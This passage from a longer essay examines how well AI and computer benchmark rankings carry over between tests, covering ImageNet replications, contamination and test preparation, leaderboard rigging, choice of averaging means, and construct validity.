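Image recognition has the longest record of how rankings carry over from one test to another. For most of the 2010s, researchers competed on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a program has to sort into categories. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test of 10,000 photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected the photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave online workers the original labelling instructions.

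Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order hardly changed. AlexNet, the program that had started the boom in 2012, fell from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent and stayed in 64th place. The relationship was close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The old test therefore predicted results on the new one with a large level error, a small size error and very few order errors. Most of the order errors that matter to a buyer are among close competitors, and the order did change at the top of the table, where the model that had been fourth came first and the former leader came third.

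The drop is more likely to have come from the new test being a little harder than from a decade of tuning models to the original test. Recht and colleagues could almost exactly restore the original scores by using only the easiest of the new photographs. If tuning had caused the drop, the later models should have lost the most, since they had more opportunity for it, but they lost slightly less. The absolute score depended on small details of how people had selected the images.

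In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt generalises from results like these. He argues that benchmarks are useful for ranking models, because accuracy figures rarely carry over even between similar datasets. One of his examples is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy web material to make it as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

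*Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) reported a less encouraging result. It tested models with ImageNet accuracies between 57 and 83 per cent on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. On several of the six, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not consistently do better. This test is closer than ImageNot to what a user does, which is to apply an already trained model to a new job. ImageNot tested whether a design remains better when researchers retrain it on new data, and that can be true even if the finished models do not transfer well.

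A proxy can also become less predictive among the best models. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' scores on the original labels with their scores on more careful labels for the same images. The two sets of scores rose together almost linearly among the weaker half of the models, but the relationship was looser among the best ones. Some models already agreed with the careful labels more often than the original labels did, so further gains on the original test could come partly from learning the errors in its labels.

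Results for language models are more mixed. *SHELF* (2026) tested 24 embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting, on an artificial set of library-cataloguing tasks. Before running most of the comparisons, the researchers set a minimum rank correlation of 0.6 with two collections of natural text. All eight comparisons met that minimum, so the artificial test was a fair guide to how the models ranked on natural text, even if their scores differed.

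Agents are harder to rank because the scaffold affects the result. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimated each model's capability after adjusting for its scaffold and the difficulty of its tasks. On some benchmarks, the new ranking was close to the published one, with a correlation of at least 0.85. On others, the ranking depended on whether the analyst treated differences between scaffolds and tasks as part of a model's capability or as measurement error.

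### Training for the test

Hardt gives a reason why language models may not keep the stable rankings of the ImageNet era. The entrants to ImageNet learned from the same training images, but language models learn from huge collections of text that outsiders cannot inspect. One model may have seen many more questions like those on the test. Suppose, as a simplification, that

score = general ability + preparation for the test

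If model A has an ability of 70 and gains 15 points from test preparation, and model B has an ability of 78 and gains 2, then A scores 85 and B scores 80. The test ranks A above B, although B would do better at any job that the preparation doesn't help with. Scores become a worse measure of ability as developers prepare their models more and differ more in how much they prepare them.

Researchers can test this explanation by giving every model the same preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports earlier work in which models' rankings differed considerably between related tasks, but agreed much better after researchers trained each model on the same task-specific data. The paper obtains a similar result with a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data. The models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics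 problems, GSM8K and MathQA, before this training and much more consistently after it.

In these experiments, manipulation of AI tests works through an omitted factor, preparation, just as padding a program manipulates IPC through the instruction count. Holding preparation equal restores much of the agreement. But preparation is harder to measure than an instruction count, and it can be useful. A company whose work closely resembles the test benefits from a well-prepared model and should prefer the ordinary ranking.

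When a leaderboard combines many tasks, a developer can choose which datasets to include in training and how much to emphasize each. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats the tasks as voters and the models as candidates, so this selective training amounts to winning over chosen voters.

Developers can also raise a score without improving any model, by entering several versions and publishing the best result. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) cites evidence that companies tried up to 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, before making one public. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the highest score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. *LLM Olympiad* proposes that developers submit one final version before anyone outside the organising team has seen the questions.

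Contamination can barely change how models rank and still badly distort estimates of how fast AI is getting cheaper. Zhu cites a price index for AI based on benchmark scores. Leaving out the benchmarks with signs of contamination produced almost the same ranking of models (a correlation of 0.998), but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Even with a correlation that high across many models, a few close rivals could have switched places.

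### The choice of average

A suite of tests produces several results, and the method of averaging them can decide which system wins. Suppose two machines run two programs, with these invented speeds in runs per hour:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine X | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Machine Y | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

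X has the higher arithmetic mean, Y has the higher harmonic mean (the number of programs divided by the sum of 1 ÷ speed), and their geometric means are equal. All three calculations are correct, but they suit different users. Someone who needs to run each program once will wait 36 minutes with X and 27 with Y, so the harmonic mean ranks them correctly for that user. Someone who runs each program for an hour and wants as many runs as possible will get 12 from X and 9 from Y, so the arithmetic mean is the right one to use. Doubling either program's speed raises the geometric mean by the same amount.

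*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) shows this happens with real machines. Across more than 9,000 sets of SPEC results, the arithmetic and harmonic means correlate strongly, but one Supermicro server has a slightly higher arithmetic mean than an NEC server, while the NEC server's harmonic mean is 19 per cent higher. A buyer who used the wrong mean could choose the less suitable machine.

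AI leaderboards have the same difficulty, and nobody agrees on the right mixture of tasks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions using four different mixtures of subjects. Some pairs of models could change places, changing which one a buyer would have selected, even while the overall ranking stayed much the same. The ECI does not remove this problem, because its result depends on which benchmarks exist. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its own field.

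Averaging ranks instead of scores creates another problem. Hardt points out that adding weak models to a leaderboard can change the order of the leaders. Suppose only two models are ranked, and P beats Q on two tasks but loses on a third. P leads with an average rank of 1.33, against 1.67 for Q. Now add two models that do worse than both on the first two tasks but finish between Q and P on the third. P drops to fourth on that task and its average rank becomes 2, while Q's stays at 1.67, so Q now leads even though neither model's scores have changed.

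### Evidence that a test measures what it claims to

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test captures what it is supposed to measure, such as mathematical reasoning rather than familiarity with one set of problems. *Measuring what matters*, a 2025 review by Bean, Kearns and colleagues that Zhu cites, found that only 53.4 per cent of 445 language-model benchmarks offered any evidence of construct validity. Only 16 per cent gave margins of error or used statistical tests when comparing models. Without a margin of error, a reader cannot tell whether a small lead on a leaderboard is due to chance.

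Zhu suggests that designers of a new benchmark check whether it forms a separate factor after allowing for release dates, which would suggest that it measures something distinct. Zhu also suggests checking whether several factors drawn from existing benchmarks predict its scores better than a single average does. The four economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor. Three factors explained 81 per cent of the variation in their scores, compared with 77 per cent for a single average. But using three factors improved predictions for most of the other benchmarks too, so the gain was not evidence of a special economic ability.

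Both checks compare tests with other tests, so, as Zhu acknowledges, they do not show whether a high score predicts how well a model does professional work outside the benchmark. To find out, researchers have to collect people's results as well as the models' scores. The British study of medical advice collected both and found them largely uncorrelated.
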